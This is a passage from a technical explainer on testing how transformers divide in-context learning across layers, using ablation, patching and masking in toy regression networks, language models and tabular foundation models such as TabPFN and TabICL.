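Zero ablation replaces the 9 with 0, and the prediction drops to 0. But 0 is also the square of 0, so the network can't distinguish a missing value from an input of 0.

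Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a batch of inputs. If the new input is 1 in half of the sequences and 3 in the other half, the average square is 5 and the prediction becomes 12.75. This replacement removes information about the particular input and keeps the activation's typical size, although no input in the batch has a square of 5.

Patching replaces a value in one run with a value from another. If the experimenter runs the network on a sequence that ends in 2, records the stored square and inserts it into the original run, the prediction becomes 2.55 · 4 = 10.2, exactly what the network predicts when the new input is 2. The experimenter can therefore compare the patched prediction with a specific expected number, whereas an ablation mostly shows that something got worse.

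### Why damage alone can't show a split

In both squaring networks, layer 2 copies each input and its square to the label token that follows. Ablating layer 2 leaves the last layer with no inputs next to the labels, and both networks predict 0 instead of 22.95, even though the use claim holds for only one of them.

Larger networks have the same problem. Almost any account of their lower layers predicts that removing one will raise the error. If a network prepares its features first, removing a lower layer leaves the features incomplete. If it alternates between preparing features and learning, the removal also deletes an early round of learning. If the layer only pairs inputs with labels, the network still needs it. In every case, the later layers also receive a residual stream that lacks something it contained during training.

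More selective removals are more informative. For example, blocking attention between tokens in the lower layers, except the attention that copies inputs to labels, should raise the error only if the network starts learning in those layers.

### Swapping the features of one example

A sharper test for the feature-map task is to replace the features of one example with those of another input and compare the resulting change in the model's prediction with the change ridge regression implies. In the squaring example with λ = 1, the features are 1 and 4, the labels are 3 and 12, and ridge regression predicts 25.5 for the input 3. If the first example's feature is replaced with 4, the square of 2, but its label stays at 3, the fitted weight becomes (4·3 + 4·12)/(4² + 4² + 1) = 60/33, or about 1.82, and the ridge prediction falls to about 16.4.

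In a network that takes a single gradient step from zero, with a step size of 0.1, the swap would move the prediction in the opposite direction, raising it from 22.95 to 27. This is because one step only adds up the products of features and labels, and the swap makes one of those products larger. Removing the features would damage both networks, but only one of them responds to the swap as ridge regression does.

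The timing of the swap also matters. A network that takes two such steps predicts 26.4 without a swap and 10.8 if the swap comes before both steps. If the swap comes between them, it predicts 13.2, because it has already fitted its weight to the old feature. An experimenter can use this difference to test a proposed split layer. Changing the input itself from 1 to 2, keeping the label 3 and running the whole network gives the reference prediction of 10.8. If a swap at the split layer gives the same prediction, the network had probably learned nothing from that example before the split.

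In Guo and colleagues' networks, the experimenter would first have to find where the activations store the features. One way is to fit

h ≈ Ax + CΦ*(x) + b

over many inputs, where h is the activation at the split layer, and then add C(Φ*(x′) − Φ*(x)) to swap the features of x for those of x′. Because the fit includes x, the swap leaves any linear copy of the raw input in place. A second run should swap the complete activation. If the features alone move the prediction as far as the complete activation does, the upper layers probably take nothing else from that input, which would support the interface claim. If they move it less far, the upper layers may use the raw input, or the network may store part of the features in a form that C misses.

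Once the network has copied the features to the label token, the experimenter has to change them in both tokens. The number of examples also matters. In the base setting, swapping an example's features typically shifts the label that would fit them by about 1, ten times the noise. After 40 examples, this makes the swapped pair an outlier unlike anything in training, and the network might depart from ridge regression for that reason alone. After ten examples, half of the 20 directions are still undetermined, so the swapped pair is much more plausible. Guo and colleagues report no patching experiments, but this one would need only their trained networks.

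### Four circuits in a two-layer transformer

Gibson and colleagues used mean ablation to find out which connections a small transformer needs. They generated each training sequence from one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They used the same K ten-state chains throughout training.

A network can memorise the K chains and use the sequence to recognise which one it comes from, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which also works for chains it wasn't trained on. Either approach can use how often single states occur or how often one state follows another, so there are four strategies. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went on to memorise. With more, they learned to generalise from pairs of states, though Gibson and colleagues estimate that they would eventually switch to memorising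 unless there were more than about 7,000 chains.

To trace the circuits, they divided the network into 23 connections between its parts and recorded the vector that each connection carried for 512 sequences. They replaced the vectors with the batch mean, one connection at a time, and measured how far the network's predicted probabilities moved. Connections whose effect exceeded a set threshold formed a provisional circuit. As a check, they ablated all the other connections together and tried adding and removing single ones, which led them to adjust three of the four circuits.

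| Strategy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | Attention averages the states, and the feed-forward block turns the average into a prediction. | Not needed |
| Generalise from pairs | Attention fetches the previous state, and the feed-forward block re-encodes the pair. | Attention finds earlier occurrences of the current state and collects what followed them. |
| Memorise, using single states | Attention averages the states, and the feed-forward block combines the average with the current state. | The feed-forward block helps to retrieve the memorised probabilities. |
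| Memorise, using pairs | Attention fetches the previous state, and the feed-forward block encodes the pair. | Attention averages the encoded pairs, and the feed-forward block decodes the average together with the current state. |

The circuit in the last row encodes, pools and decodes. If λ is the encoding of a pair and sₙ is the current state, it computes

φₙ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and then a prediction ψ(sₙ, φₙ).

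The encoding has to be nonlinear because the sequences AABB and ABAB contain A and B equally often, and an average of linear encodings would retain little more than those frequencies. The feed-forward block in layer 1 therefore has to encode each pair before the attention step in layer 2 pools the pairs.

This resembles the account in which lower layers prepare features and upper layers learn from them, but the upper layer only recognises one of the chains stored in the weights. In its memorising phases, the network doesn't generalise to new chains. So the reuse claim can be false even when the layers divide the work cleanly. The order is also less surprising in a two-layer network, which has little room to alternate between the two jobs.

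To test the pooled vector, Gibson and colleagues took the output of the second attention step on a sequence from one chain and patched it into a run on a sequence from a second chain. The network then predicted by applying the first chain's probabilities to the current state of the second sequence. All the information about which chain to use therefore passed through that vector, while the current state reached the last block by another route.

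Ablation and patching sometimes gave different results. For networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the patch still worked, but the circuit performed much less well with all other connections ablated, and restoring single connections helped only a little. The patch shows that the pooled vector determines the choice of chain. The ablation is a more demanding test because the few remaining connections have to reproduce the whole prediction.

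### When early layers choose what later layers extract

Recognising a chain takes one round of pooling in these networks. Raj and Reddy developed a theory of when several rounds are better than one, for linear regression without a feature map. In their theory, attention collects a fixed total of M numbers from the examples, either in one layer or across several. Each number is a noisy measurement of the hidden weight vector in one direction. A one-layer network must choose all M directions in advance, but a deeper one can use its early measurements to choose later directions.

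Using earlier results to choose the next direction to measure doesn't help when the weights are normally distributed. Suppose a weight has variance 1 and the measurement adds noise of variance 1. The variance after the measurement is 1/2, whether the result was 0.2 or 3. The result changes the estimate but not the uncertainty, so the best directions can all be chosen beforehand.

For contrast, Raj and Reddy built a set of 256 weight vectors from a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of the 255 branching points has its own entry in the weight vector, and only the eight entries on the path from the root to one leaf are nonzero. The sign of each entry determines which branch the path takes, and so which entry to measure next. Without noise, eight measurements in sequence identify the vector, whereas a fixed plan that measured single entries would need 128, one for each branching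 point at the lowest level.

A better fixed plan measures the sum of all the entries at each level, which also takes eight measurements. But each of these measurements spreads over many entries that are zero, so noise drowns out the signal sooner. In the setting that Raj and Reddy used, the fixed plan can resolve about three levels of the tree, and the sequential plan between five and six.

The experiment compared a deep network that could collect one number per layer with two one-layer networks, one that could collect the same total at once and one without feed-forward blocks. With normally distributed weights, all three trained networks had about the same error. With tree-structured weights, the deep network did better than the best fixed plan found, but fell short of the theoretical sequential plan. Depth gave the same advantage with ordinary linear attention and with softmax attention.

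A lower error doesn't prove that the network chooses its measurements in sequence, so they also patched the keys, which in their architecture determine what each layer measures. They ran an eight-layer network on examples from a donor leaf and recorded its keys. Then they ran it on examples from a target leaf, replacing its keys with the donor's from a chosen layer onwards. The error rose sharply when the paths to the two leaves separated near the root and the patch began in an early layer. It barely changed when the leaves were close together or the patch began late. Keys from other examples of the same leaf also had little effect on the error, so the sharp rise came from directing the later layers towards the wrong part of the tree, not from the patching itself.

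Guo and colleagues draw their weights from independent normal distributions with equal variances, so according to this theory, their networks wouldn't reduce error by making what later layers extract depend on early results. That makes the interface claim more plausible for their task than for regression in general, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true, because training could produce either of two arrangements with the same error.

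The theory also assumes that each sequence has enough examples for their inputs to vary equally in every direction. With at most 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the spread differs between sequences. Raj and Reddy cite work by Bordelon and colleagues in which depth helps with this variation by letting the network take several gradient steps. Those steps could all happen above the split layer, so they don't conflict with the interface claim either.

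The interface can still work with tree-structured weights if the lower layers supply all the features, since the upper layers can then choose among them in any order. It would fail if early learning determined which features the network computed, which is most likely when the network's vectors are too narrow to hold every feature. One could test this by training on Guo and colleagues' feature map with tree-structured weights and varying the width of the vectors.

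### Patching a learned task into an empty prompt

If a network stores the task it has learned in one activation, called a task vector, patching that activation into a prompt without examples can transfer the task. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested this on a three-layer transformer trained on linear regression with six inputs and no noise. They gave the network a list of examples, recorded its activation, and copied it into a run where the network saw only a placeholder token and a new input. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a prediction made without information about the task. The error was somewhat lower when the examples were in the prompt.

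Yang and colleagues drew the weight vectors from six normal distributions, each centred on a different unit vector. The printed covariance of 1/4 per entry would give an error of 2.33 without task information. The 1/4 is probably the standard deviation instead, since that would give an error of 1.21, which fits the reported baseline. If so, a task vector that only identified the right distribution would leave an error of 6/16 = 0.375. The error of 0.25 is lower, so the vector must also carry information about the particular weights.

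The patched run has no examples to compare the new input with, so the network must have built something like a fitted weight vector rather than relying only on the inner products between the new input and earlier ones. This result concerns a later stage than Guo and colleagues' split layer, because the patch carries what the network has learned rather than the features it learns from.

A patch may fail even if the network has learned the task. Yang and colleagues found the clearest task vectors in networks of moderate depth, and in deeper ones the information seemed to be spread over several layers. When they put a separator token between each input and its label, as earlier experiments on language models had done, no task vector emerged. Adding a term to the training loss strengthened the vectors at a layer of their choice, while the error with examples in the prompt stayed about the same.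 So the layer where a network stores the task depends partly on how it was trained, even when its predictions are equally good.

### Masking the examples from a given layer onwards

Blocking a language model's access to its in-context examples can show at which layer they stop mattering. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models five example translations between English and French, followed by a new sentence. They masked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, so the later layers had to rely on information already in the activations of the new sentence.

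They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the mask began in the early layers, the score was close to 0. As the starting layer moved through a few middle layers, the score rose by more than 20 points, then levelled off near the score without a mask. This happened around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo, between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM, and, in the 32-layer Llama 7B, around layer 14 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French.

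As a control for whether the models had stopped needing to attend to any other token by then, Sia and colleagues also masked the sentence to be translated. The models needed this attention until much later layers, and GPT-Neo and Llama never regained their normal score, wherever the mask began. So the models stop needing to attend to the examples while they still need to attend to the sentence.

They also removed the attention step from one layer at a time. For translation into French, Llama 7B did worst when attention was removed from one of layers 15 to 18, close to where its score had jumped in the masking experiment. GPT-Neo was most sensitive around layers 10 to 15. Removing attention from any one of most late layers did little harm. The later conference version by Sia, Mueller and Duh, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, adds code generation and newer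 models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and again reports a point after which the model no longer needs to attend to the context.

The models may not be learning in the sense of regression before this point. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes recognising a familiar task and applying what the model already knows from learning a new relation between inputs and labels. It isolates recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with abstract symbols. Recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, but learning did. A model that can already translate needs the examples mainly to recognise the task, as in Gibson and colleagues' memorising circuits. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the number of examples also had little effect on the layer where the score levelled off. Masking would reveal more about learning if the labels were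 abstract symbols.

*From Compression to Expression* (2025) describes this progression in more detail. It finds that the early layers compress information about the task, so that prompts for the same task produce similar activations, and that task vectors become more accurate during this stage. Later layers then expand the representation. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) identified some attention heads that recognise the task and others that learn from the examples, and their ablations supported the distinction. Recognition heads move the activation into a subspace associated with the task, and learning heads rotate it within that subspace towards the correct label. Both kinds of head could sit in the same layer, in which case masking whole layers could not separate the two jobs.

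An experimenter could apply the same masking to Guo and colleagues' networks by blocking only the final token's attention to the examples from layer ℓ onwards. If learning starts after layer 6, the error should stay at the trivial level of 1.01 for every mask that begins at layer 7 or earlier. If a mask from layer 5 gave a lower error, the first four layers must have brought some information about w to the final token. Unlike a probe for the prediction, this test could also detect fitted weights that the network has not yet multiplied by the new input's features.

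### Activations that no input produces

Interventions can mislead by creating activations that never occur in a normal run. Suppose the last layer of the squaring network also adds ten times the difference between the stored square and the actual square of the stored x. This difference is always 0 in normal runs, so the extra term has no effect. If the experimenter replaces the square 9 with 4 but leaves x at 3, the difference is −5, and the prediction is 10.2 − 50 = −39.8. The network would then seem not to use the square as a regression would, although it does on every real input.

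Patching x and its square together avoids this because both values then come from the same real input, and the prediction is 10.2. However, the patch no longer isolates the feature. Both swaps are therefore worth reporting, along with how far the patched activations lie from the normal ones.

Patching in activations from another run of the same task is another useful control. It disturbs the activations in the same way but shouldn't change what the network predicts, as with Raj and Reddy's donors from the same leaf. Masking needs a control too. Softmax attention weights always add up to one, so a token that can't attend to the examples attends more to everything else, and this extra attention may cause some of the damage.

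Normalisation can also distort the results, because removing one large vector makes all the others larger after rescaling. Gibson and colleagues partly avoided this by reusing the variance from the intact run when they normalised the altered activations.

### Later layers that make up for the damage

When an ablation has little effect, later layers may have compensated for it. Iterative learning compensates in this way automatically. On the squaring task, a network that takes three gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 predicts 22.95 after the first step, 26.39 after the second and 26.91 after the third. If the experimenter removes any one of these steps, two remain and the final prediction is 26.39. The prediction falls by only 0.52, even when the removed step is the first, which normally contributes 22.95.

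The late layers that Sia and colleagues could remove one at a time may therefore still do useful work together. A regression network could show a similar pattern, where removing feature layers does serious damage and removing learning layers does hardly any. The upper layers could then seem to do very little, even though they do all the learning.

One remedy is to remove several layers at once. With all three steps removed, the prediction is 0. Another remedy is to hold the later layers' outputs at their recorded values, so that they can't change in response to the ablation. Removing the first step then lowers the prediction by the full 22.95. Gibson and colleagues ablated all the connections outside a circuit together, which guards against the same error, since two connections that can replace each other may both look unimportant when ablated one at a time. If the ablation targets a feature,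 probes can show whether later layers rebuild it, as BERT's did after Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information.

### Patches along a misleading direction

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole activation, but the direction can combine two unrelated parts. For example, the squaring network stores x² and never uses it. Suppose its activations also contain a third coordinate that is always 0, and that the last layer would add five times this coordinate to the prediction.

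For the new input 3, the second and third coordinates are 9 and 0. For a donor input of 4, they are 16 and 0. Patching along the diagonal between these coordinates moves their sum from 9 to 16 by adding 3.5 to each. The second coordinate becomes 12.5, which has no effect on the prediction. The third becomes 3.5, which raises the prediction by 17.5, from 22.95 to 40.45. This is very close to the 40.8 that the network would predict if it used the square, so the patch seems to confirm the use claim even though it is false for this network.

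Patching the two coordinates separately reveals the error. The second coordinate has no effect on the prediction, and the third is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. The risk of this error is greatest when the experimenter searches for the direction that changes the prediction most, because this search favors such combinations.

However, a network can spread a feature it uses over many coordinates, including some that no later layer reads, so an unused part in a successful direction doesn't by itself make the patch an illusion. The test is whether the part that later layers do read varies with the feature in normal runs, and in the example it doesn't. If the experimenter fitted the activations to the feature, as in the swap proposed for Guo and colleagues' networks, the third coordinate would get a coefficient of zero and the prediction would stay at 22.95.

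## The same tests on tabular prediction models in use

A tabular foundation model is a transformer that does in-context learning on tables. The user gives it rows with known labels, such as past patients and their diagnoses, and new rows whose labels it must predict. Its developers pretrain it on many tables, mostly synthetic ones that follow many different rules.

These models are already in use. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a recent TabPFN model, lists 98 published applications in healthcare and the life sciences, including early detection of pancreatic cancer and staging of liver fibrosis.

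The task resembles that of Guo and colleagues' networks, but those networks could build a single feature map into their weights because Φ* never changed. A tabular model has to infer from each table which functions of the columns matter, so it chooses features partly by learning from the examples.

### One stack or three

TabPFN-v2 gives each cell of the table its own vector. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes how a row with d columns becomes d + 1 vectors, one for each column and one for the label. In a new row, a placeholder fills the label position. Attention alternates between the features of a row and the rows of the table. After 12 blocks, an output head turns the vector in the placeholder's position into a prediction. As in an ordinary transformer, every block can both compute features and compare examples.

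*TabICL* (2025) separates these jobs. One transformer processes each column, a second combines the cells of each row into a single vector, and a third, the in-context stack, compares the rows and predicts the labels. TabPFN-3 has the same design. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of the parts. In both models, the first two transformers have three blocks each and produce 512 numbers per row. The in-context stack has 12 blocks in TabICL and 24 in TabPFN-3. It holds 25.8 million of TabICL's 27.1 million parameters.

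This design seems to implement the hypothesis of prepared features and later learning. It guarantees that any information the stack gets about a row's contents passes through that row's vector. But the vector's 512 numbers can hold the raw values of many columns as well as features computed from them, and the stack's feed-forward blocks can compute more features. The interface claim, that the stack needs only features and labels, therefore remains open. The reuse claim also remains open, because the encoder (the first two transformers) and the stack were trained together and may have co-adapted.

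The encoder may do some of the learning. In the original TabICL, labels enter only at the in-context stack. *TabICLv2* (2026) adds them to the column stage and describes the column transformer as "essentially an in-context learner" within each column, so a row vector from this encoder could already contain part of a prediction.

One could test this without training anything by running TabICLv2's encoder with the labels shuffled among the rows, then passing the resulting row vectors to the stack with the correct labels. If the encoder only prepares features, accuracy should barely change. Shuffled labels might also mislead the stack, so a second run could give the encoder the same label for every row.

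### Intermediate values in TabPFN-v2

On real tables, nobody knows which features a model should compute. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave TabPFN-v2 synthetic tables with simple rules, such as z = a·b + c, and fitted linear probes to its activations. They could recover the product a·b well from the middle layers but less well from the last layers. They take this as evidence that the model multiplies first and then adds.

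The reported layers don't show that order. The probe's score for the product rises sharply at layer 6, but probes on the label position already recover the final answer at layer 5, along with a, b, c and the product.

The product a·b and the answer z = a·b + c might appear together simply because a linear probe that can read z and c can subtract c from z to get a·b. The probe would succeed even if the model had never represented the product separately. A rule such as z = (a·b + c)² would make a better test, because no weighted sum of z and the inputs equals a·b.

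Gupta and colleagues also applied the model's output head to the earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. The head's predictions approached the right answer only around layers 7 and 8, two or three layers after a linear probe could recover it. The layers in between may mostly convert the answer into the format the output head uses. An experimenter who relied on the output head alone would conclude that the model finishes learning later than it does.

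For the rule z = αx + βy, Gupta and colleagues probed for the coefficients α and β. They first ran the model separately on many tables with different coefficients and fitted one probe to the activations from all the runs. The probe did poorly even on its own training data. They then combined the tables into one, adding a column whose value identified the coefficient pair. Probes trained within this table recovered the coefficients well, and their performance rose sharply at layer 6.

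The second result is weaker than it looks, as Gupta and colleagues recognise. The added column tells the model which group a row belongs to, and a probe that detects the group can learn which coefficients go with it. They left the added column's own vector out of the probe's input, but attention across features can copy its content into the other vectors. Each vector in TabPFN-v2 has 192 entries, so if the groups' vectors point in different enough directions, a linear probe on one vector can assign arbitrary values to as many as 192 groups. Testing the probe on coefficient pairs left out of its training would show whether it detects the coefficients or only the group.

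The failure across tables is also hard to interpret. The probe's input contained the activations of every row, or 57,600 numbers for 100 rows with three vectors each. Unless it was trained on more than 57,600 tables, an ordinary least-squares probe should have fit its training data perfectly, whether or not the activations encode the coefficients. Poor training accuracy therefore suggests a problem with fitting the probe.

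Rescaling could be another cause. If the model standardises the labels of each table, as is common in regression, then without noise α = β = 1 and α = β = 2 produce identical inputs, so no probe could tell them apart. In a combined table, one scale applies to all the groups, so the difference remains. The model may also never compute coefficients, since the second form of the ridge prediction uses only comparisons between examples. Akyürek and colleagues' probes recovered the weights across separate sequences, so a small transformer can encode them consistently, but these experiments don't show whether TabPFN-v2 does.

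Causal evidence comes from TabPFN-2.5, the next model in the family, which keeps the alternating design but has 24 blocks. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports the results of patching and ablating the attention heads that work across features, on two synthetic regression datasets. One head mattered two to five times as much as the others at its peak layer, and that layer differed between tasks of different complexity. If the layer where the important computation happens depends on the task, no single split layer will suit every table.

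### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025), in *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*, compared three models on 15 real binary classification tasks. They skipped a layer, swapped two layers or ran a layer twice, without retraining. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one.

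They also trained probes to predict the class from one layer's activations and tested the probes on other layers. They used only new rows, because the vectors of labelled rows contain their labels. A probe trained on an early layer often worked on later ones, but the reverse was not true.

| Model in the 2025 study | Probes moved to other layers | Skipping a layer | Swapping two layers | Original output head on earlier layers |
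|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | Work better on later layers than on earlier ones, but only among the early layers | Most harm in early layers, little in late ones | Most harm in early layers | Works fairly well |
| TabPFN-v2 | Clearest difference between the two directions | Several middle layers are essential | Large loss in the middle layers too | Needs retraining for each layer |
| TabICL (in-context stack) | Smallest difference between the two directions | Most harm in early layers, little in late ones | Most harm in early layers | Works fairly well |

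The residual stream would explain why the probes transfer in one direction. Suppose layer 3 writes evidence about the class into one coordinate, and layer 8 writes better evidence into another. A probe trained after layer 3 can still read its coordinate after layer 8, but a probe trained after layer 8 relies on a coordinate that is empty after layer 3. This would happen whether the earlier layers had prepared features or begun to learn, so the one-way transfer doesn't help decide between the two accounts.

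The layer-skipping results are more informative about the architecture. TabPFN-v1 and TabICL's in-context stack both use one vector per row and depend mainly on their early layers. TabPFN-v2, which has to relate columns and compare rows in the same 12 blocks, also depends on its middle layers.

Repeating a layer usually did little harm and improved the results on some tasks, but in language models, repeating a single layer is very damaging. A layer that can usefully process its own output may be performing one step of a repeated refinement, although repeating a layer that barely changes its input would also do little harm. The study used a single data split and one trained copy of each model, so small differences between layers are uncertain.

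*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reports a larger contrast between the two designs. The study forced attention across rows to be uniform in chosen blocks, so that every new row received the same average of the labelled rows, whatever its contents. On 49 datasets, doing this to one block or two neighbouring blocks of TabICLv2 lowered accuracy by at most about four points on average. The same change in layer 9 of TabPFN-v2 lowered it by 39 points.

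TabPFN-v2 therefore seems to perform an essential comparison of rows in a single layer. In TabICLv2, the remaining ten or eleven blocks can apparently make up for the loss, and the encoder may already have done some of the comparing, since it also receives the labels.

### What a separate readout for each layer measures

Researchers test how early a model could stop by training a new output head for each layer and leaving everything else frozen. This is a freeze-and-retrain experiment with a very small new upper part. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the new head can itself learn a table's rule.

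Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained such heads on synthetic tables for six models, including TabPFN-v1, TabPFN-v2, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. They tested the heads on 49 real two-class tasks, most of which had 500 rows or fewer. Every model predicted well from fairly early layers, and performance rose abruptly rather than evenly from layer to layer.

These heads have the same weights for every table and process one new row at a time. They can't compare that row with the labelled ones, so they can't learn a new table's rule. If they predict well after some layer, the layers up to that point must already have learned from the examples. The heads therefore give better evidence of where learning starts than an ordinary probe would.

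Early learning in TabICL fits its design, because the encoder finishes before the first of these layers. In TabPFN-v2, an abrupt rise could mean that a few layers of preparation come first. The study offers some support for this by measuring how much further apart rows of different classes lie than rows of the same class. In models with separate vectors for features and labels, this gap grew slightly earlier in the feature vectors. In TabPFN-v2 the gap jumped at layer 5, which is also where Gupta and colleagues could first read the answer. That fits the order claim, but the features that separate the classes may depend on the labels in the table, in which case learning has begun before the features are complete.

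Gong and colleagues fitted their readouts differently. They studied TabPFN-3's 24 in-context blocks, numbered 0 to 23, on 272 classification datasets. For 72 of these datasets, they trained a separate linear readout for each layer and dataset, using half of the new rows with their true labels. Accuracy rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23, a gain of 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.8).

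Such a readout can learn the rule from its own training rows, so the 82.2% at layer 2 could come entirely from good features, even if the model had learned nothing from the examples by then. Results from TabPFN-3's own output head are ambiguous in the same way, because the head predicts by comparing a new row with the labelled rows and averaging their labels. When the head was applied to every layer, its score rose from 80.4% to 87.4%. Both curves show that the row vectors become more useful with depth, but neither shows at which layer the model starts learning from the examples.

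The gain was also uneven. The fitted readouts reached 84.2% at layer 9 and 85.4% at layer 19, then fell back to 84.2% at layer 21. At the last layer they were less accurate than the model's own head, although both used the same vectors for the new rows. The fitted readouts evidently miss some of the information in the vectors, so differences of about a percentage point between layers may reflect the readout more than the model.

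### Predictions that settle early

Rows differ widely in ways that averages over a dataset don't show. Gong and colleagues applied TabPFN-3's own head at every layer to follow the predicted class of 105,801 new rows. For 72.2% of them, the class at layer 9 was already the final one and changed at most once across all layers. It could not have changed after layer 9, because leaving the final class and returning to it would take two changes. The 72.2% slightly understates how many predictions had settled, because another 15.8% also had their final class at layer 9 but changed more than once, and some of these may have made all their changes earlier.

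An early prediction can be wrong. Gong and colleagues ranked rows by ambiguity, meaning how close a row's nearest neighbour of another class was compared with its nearest neighbour of the same class. Ambiguous rows gained more accuracy between layers 9 and 23 than well-separated ones. But later layers corrected only about 30% of the wrong layer 9 predictions for the most ambiguous rows, compared with 50% for the clearest. Ambiguous rows could still gain more accuracy because they had many more errors to correct.

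The activations also kept changing after the prediction had settled. In 60 datasets where early settling was common, Gong and colleagues counted the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance in activations among the rows that settled early. The average rose from 22.8 at layer 9 to 28.0 at layer 20, then fell to 13.3 at layer 23. A stable prediction therefore doesn't mean that the remaining layers have stopped processing the data, although these changes may not be useful for those rows.

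Developers can still save some computation by running fewer layers. In *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter stopped a tabular model once a layer's own prediction head gave a good enough prediction. This made the model up to 1.3 times faster on 34 small tasks, with negligible loss in predictive performance. *TabSwift* describes a model that sets the number of layers separately for each row.

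### Redundant layers or distinct ones

The two 2026 studies draw different conclusions about depth. Balef and colleagues see mainly repeated refinement by layers whose work overlaps, whereas Gong and colleagues conclude that the later layers perform distinct operations whose order matters.

| | Balef and colleagues (2026) | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Six models on 49 two-class tasks, mostly small | TabPFN-3 on 272 classification tasks |
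| Changing the trained layers | Skipping one middle or late layer usually does little harm. Swapping layers does more. | Shuffling all 24 blocks lowers accuracy from 80.6% to 65.0%, and reversing them lowers it to 68.2% (60 tasks). |
| Repeating one block | A small model trained with a single block, run six times, matches a six-block model. | Replacing the trained blocks with repeats of one of them costs 8.8 points on average (10 tasks). |

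The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both find that the order of layers matters. Skipping one layer is a much milder change than shuffling 24 layers, and later layers can compensate for it. Balef and colleagues observed this directly with their layer-by-layer heads: performance dropped after the skipped layer and then recovered. In most models, it did not recover when they skipped the first layer.

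A more important difference between the repetition experiments is whether the model was trained to repeat a block. Balef and colleagues trained their looped model from the start to use one block six times. It was a version of nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN-v2, and had 0.75 million parameters instead of 3.7 million. Gong and colleagues took one block from a trained 24-block model and made it process its own output, which it had never done in training.

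A calculation shows how both results can hold for the same kind of computation. Suppose a regression has curvature 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature c by 1 − ηc. Two layers with step sizes 1/4 and 1 solve the problem exactly, because the first removes all the error in the steep direction and the second removes the rest.

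Repeating the second layer instead would multiply the error in the steep direction by (−3)² = 9. Repeating the first would leave 56% of the error in the flat direction. A network trained to use a single step size could learn a step size of 0.4, which leaves 36% of the error in both directions after two steps and about 5% after six. Repeating a layer of the trained two-layer network is therefore harmful, even though every layer in this example does gradient descent.

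A failed repetition therefore doesn't show that the layers do different jobs. The reordering results are better evidence of that, since swapping the two steps in the example would change nothing. But the reordering results could still come from a format that changes from layer to layer rather than from different kinds of computation.

The looped model bears more directly on the division of work, because it uses the same weights to handle features and compare rows on every pass. It performs about as well as six separate blocks, so at this scale a good tabular model evidently doesn't need separate weights for preparing features and learning from them. The looped block might still behave differently on its sixth pass than on its first, because its input has changed, and the six-block model might divide the work in a way the looped one doesn't. Balef and colleagues note that their small models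 remain less accurate than TabPFN-2.5.

### A transplant that these models allow

Guo and colleagues had to choose a split layer and build a connector large enough to pair inputs with labels. A transplant between TabICL and TabPFN-3 would be cleaner because the split is part of both models' design, both encoders produce 512 numbers per row, and each in-context stack could keep its own way of adding the labels.

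An experimenter could run a table through TabICL's encoder, apply a linear connector to each row vector separately, and feed the results to TabPFN-3's stack. The connector, a 512 × 512 matrix plus a bias vector, would have about 263,000 weights, around 1% as many as TabICL's stack.

The experimenter could fit this connector by direct matching, using the row vectors that both encoders produce for the same synthetic tables. If the combined model predicted well on new tables, TabPFN-3's stack would have learned from another encoder's features, as the reuse claim requires. The original TabICL is a better source than TabICLv2 because its encoder receives no labels and so can't pass on a partial prediction.

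A successful transplant would need to be compared with a simple baseline, logistic regression on TabICL's row vectors. If the regression did equally well, the encoder would have made the task so easy that almost any stack could finish it. A second control should use an encoder with random weights, since the stack might need little more than the raw columns. For a failed transplant, the control would be to swap encoders and stacks between two copies of TabICL trained from different starting weights. If those swaps failed too, the format or the connector would probably be the cause, regardless of what the stacks can learn.

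The stack could also receive features that the experimenter knows exactly. Each synthetic table would use a random feature map Φ*, with the label 1 where w·Φ*(x) is positive and 0 elsewhere. The connector would be trained on some maps and tested on others. Averaging the predictions of many weight vectors w that fit the labelled rows approximates the best possible predictions for such a table. This average would serve as a benchmark for a model in everyday use, as the ridge prediction did for Guo and colleagues.
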